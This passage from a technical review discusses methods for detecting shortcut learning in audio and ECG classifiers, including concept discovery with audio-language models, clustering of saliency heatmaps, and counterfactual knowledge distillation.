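Like OSCAR, this method needs a named attribute. For an ECG network, someone could test the type of recording machine, using segments of the heartbeat as blocks. But if nobody thinks of the machine, neither method will flag it. Hinns and Martens' Segment Attribution Tables have a similar limit when a watermark isn't on the list of regions to look for.

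### Describing what recurs in words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, get closer to an open search by having language models describe what the important parts of the input have in common. They worked with sound recordings:

1. Silence different combinations of 100-millisecond pieces of a recording, and use the changes in the classifier's output to estimate how important each piece is.
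2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Have a text model condense each audio model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that set the class apart from the others.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models lead to it.

They tested this on five classes of sound, each paired with a second sound that often accompanies it. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings in which the second sound always accompanied the target, and another on recordings without it. The table shows how well the first classifier did on recordings with and without the second sound. The score averages its accuracy on the target class and its accuracy on all other sounds together.

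| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without | Matching concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The score dropped significantly for four pairs, so those classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method identified three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, it produced only "Continuous Sound", and a person would have to listen to the recordings to work out that this meant wind. The method also correctly did not flag the clock, which suggests that it doesn't simply list every background sound, although this is only one case.

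Bolaños and colleagues add that the shortcut concepts never appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound. This comparison is fair only if both kinds of classifier were explained on recordings that contain the second sound, because an explanation should not show laughter for any model if the recording has none.

The audio models also make mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion and a small dog's cry as sneezing. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, four of the six led to "Beep" and three led to "Applause". Half of the 30 recordings contained music, and Bolaños and colleagues think short snippets of it sounded like beeps. They present this as a strength of the method, because it can reveal shortcuts that nobody planned. It may have done so here, but they didn't remove the music to test whether the classifier relied on it.

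The approach relies on models that can describe the input in words. Describing everyday sounds is easier than describing ECGs, for which a program that measures intervals and wave heights might have to replace the audio models.

### Shortcut or subtype of a disease

A group of similar heatmaps can reflect a subtype of a disease rather than a shortcut. Wagner and colleagues clustered ECG heatmaps to look for such subtypes, starting with two they already knew, old infarctions of the front wall and of the lower wall of the heart. They lined up the heartbeats and clustered the patients separately by average beat, by the network's inner activations, and by saliency heatmap. The heatmaps separated the two kinds of infarction best.

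Wagner and colleagues chose the clustering program and its settings for each description by how well the result matched the known diagnoses, which is impossible when the groups are unknown. The comparison therefore shows the best results possible.

They then applied the approach to infarctions of the heart's front wall and septum (the wall between its chambers), where they had no particular subtypes to look for. To interpret the two clusters, they found the leads and times where the average heatmaps differed most, then compared the average ECGs there. They describe the subgroups as clinically meaningful but trace them to the criteria doctors used to label the dataset. So a cluster can also reflect how people made the diagnosis, rather than a new subtype or a shortcut in the usual sense.

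Clustering doesn't separate shortcuts from medically valid features, since a copyright tag and a Q wave both produce a tight group of similar heatmaps. As with a single suspicious heatmap, someone has to change the feature and run the network again. Suppose a cluster of ECGs flagged for ischaemia all contain mains hum, the 50 or 60 Hz interference from the power supply. A researcher could filter the hum out of these recordings, add hum to recordings that have none, and filter clean recordings to check that filtering alone doesn't change the score.

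If removing the hum lowers the score and adding it raises the score, the network uses the hum. A valid sign, such as a lowered ST segment, would give the same result, so the test shows only that the network uses the feature. A cardiologist has to judge whether the feature is related to the disease, and may need data from other hospitals if no guideline lists it.

Delzer and Bender's comparison of methods for correcting networks gives some support to combining experiments with expert judgement. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes each image just enough to flip the network's decision and shows the result to a teacher. If the teacher sees no change in the true class, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It came first in six of nine tests and raised accuracy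 on one balanced set of squares from 51.1% to 94.5%. Nobody has to cluster heatmaps or name the shortcut in advance.

However, the method made no difference on one version of the cancer images, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Bender is also one of the method's inventors. The teacher in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, not a person. A cardiologist judging thousands of altered ECGs would be slower and probably less consistent.
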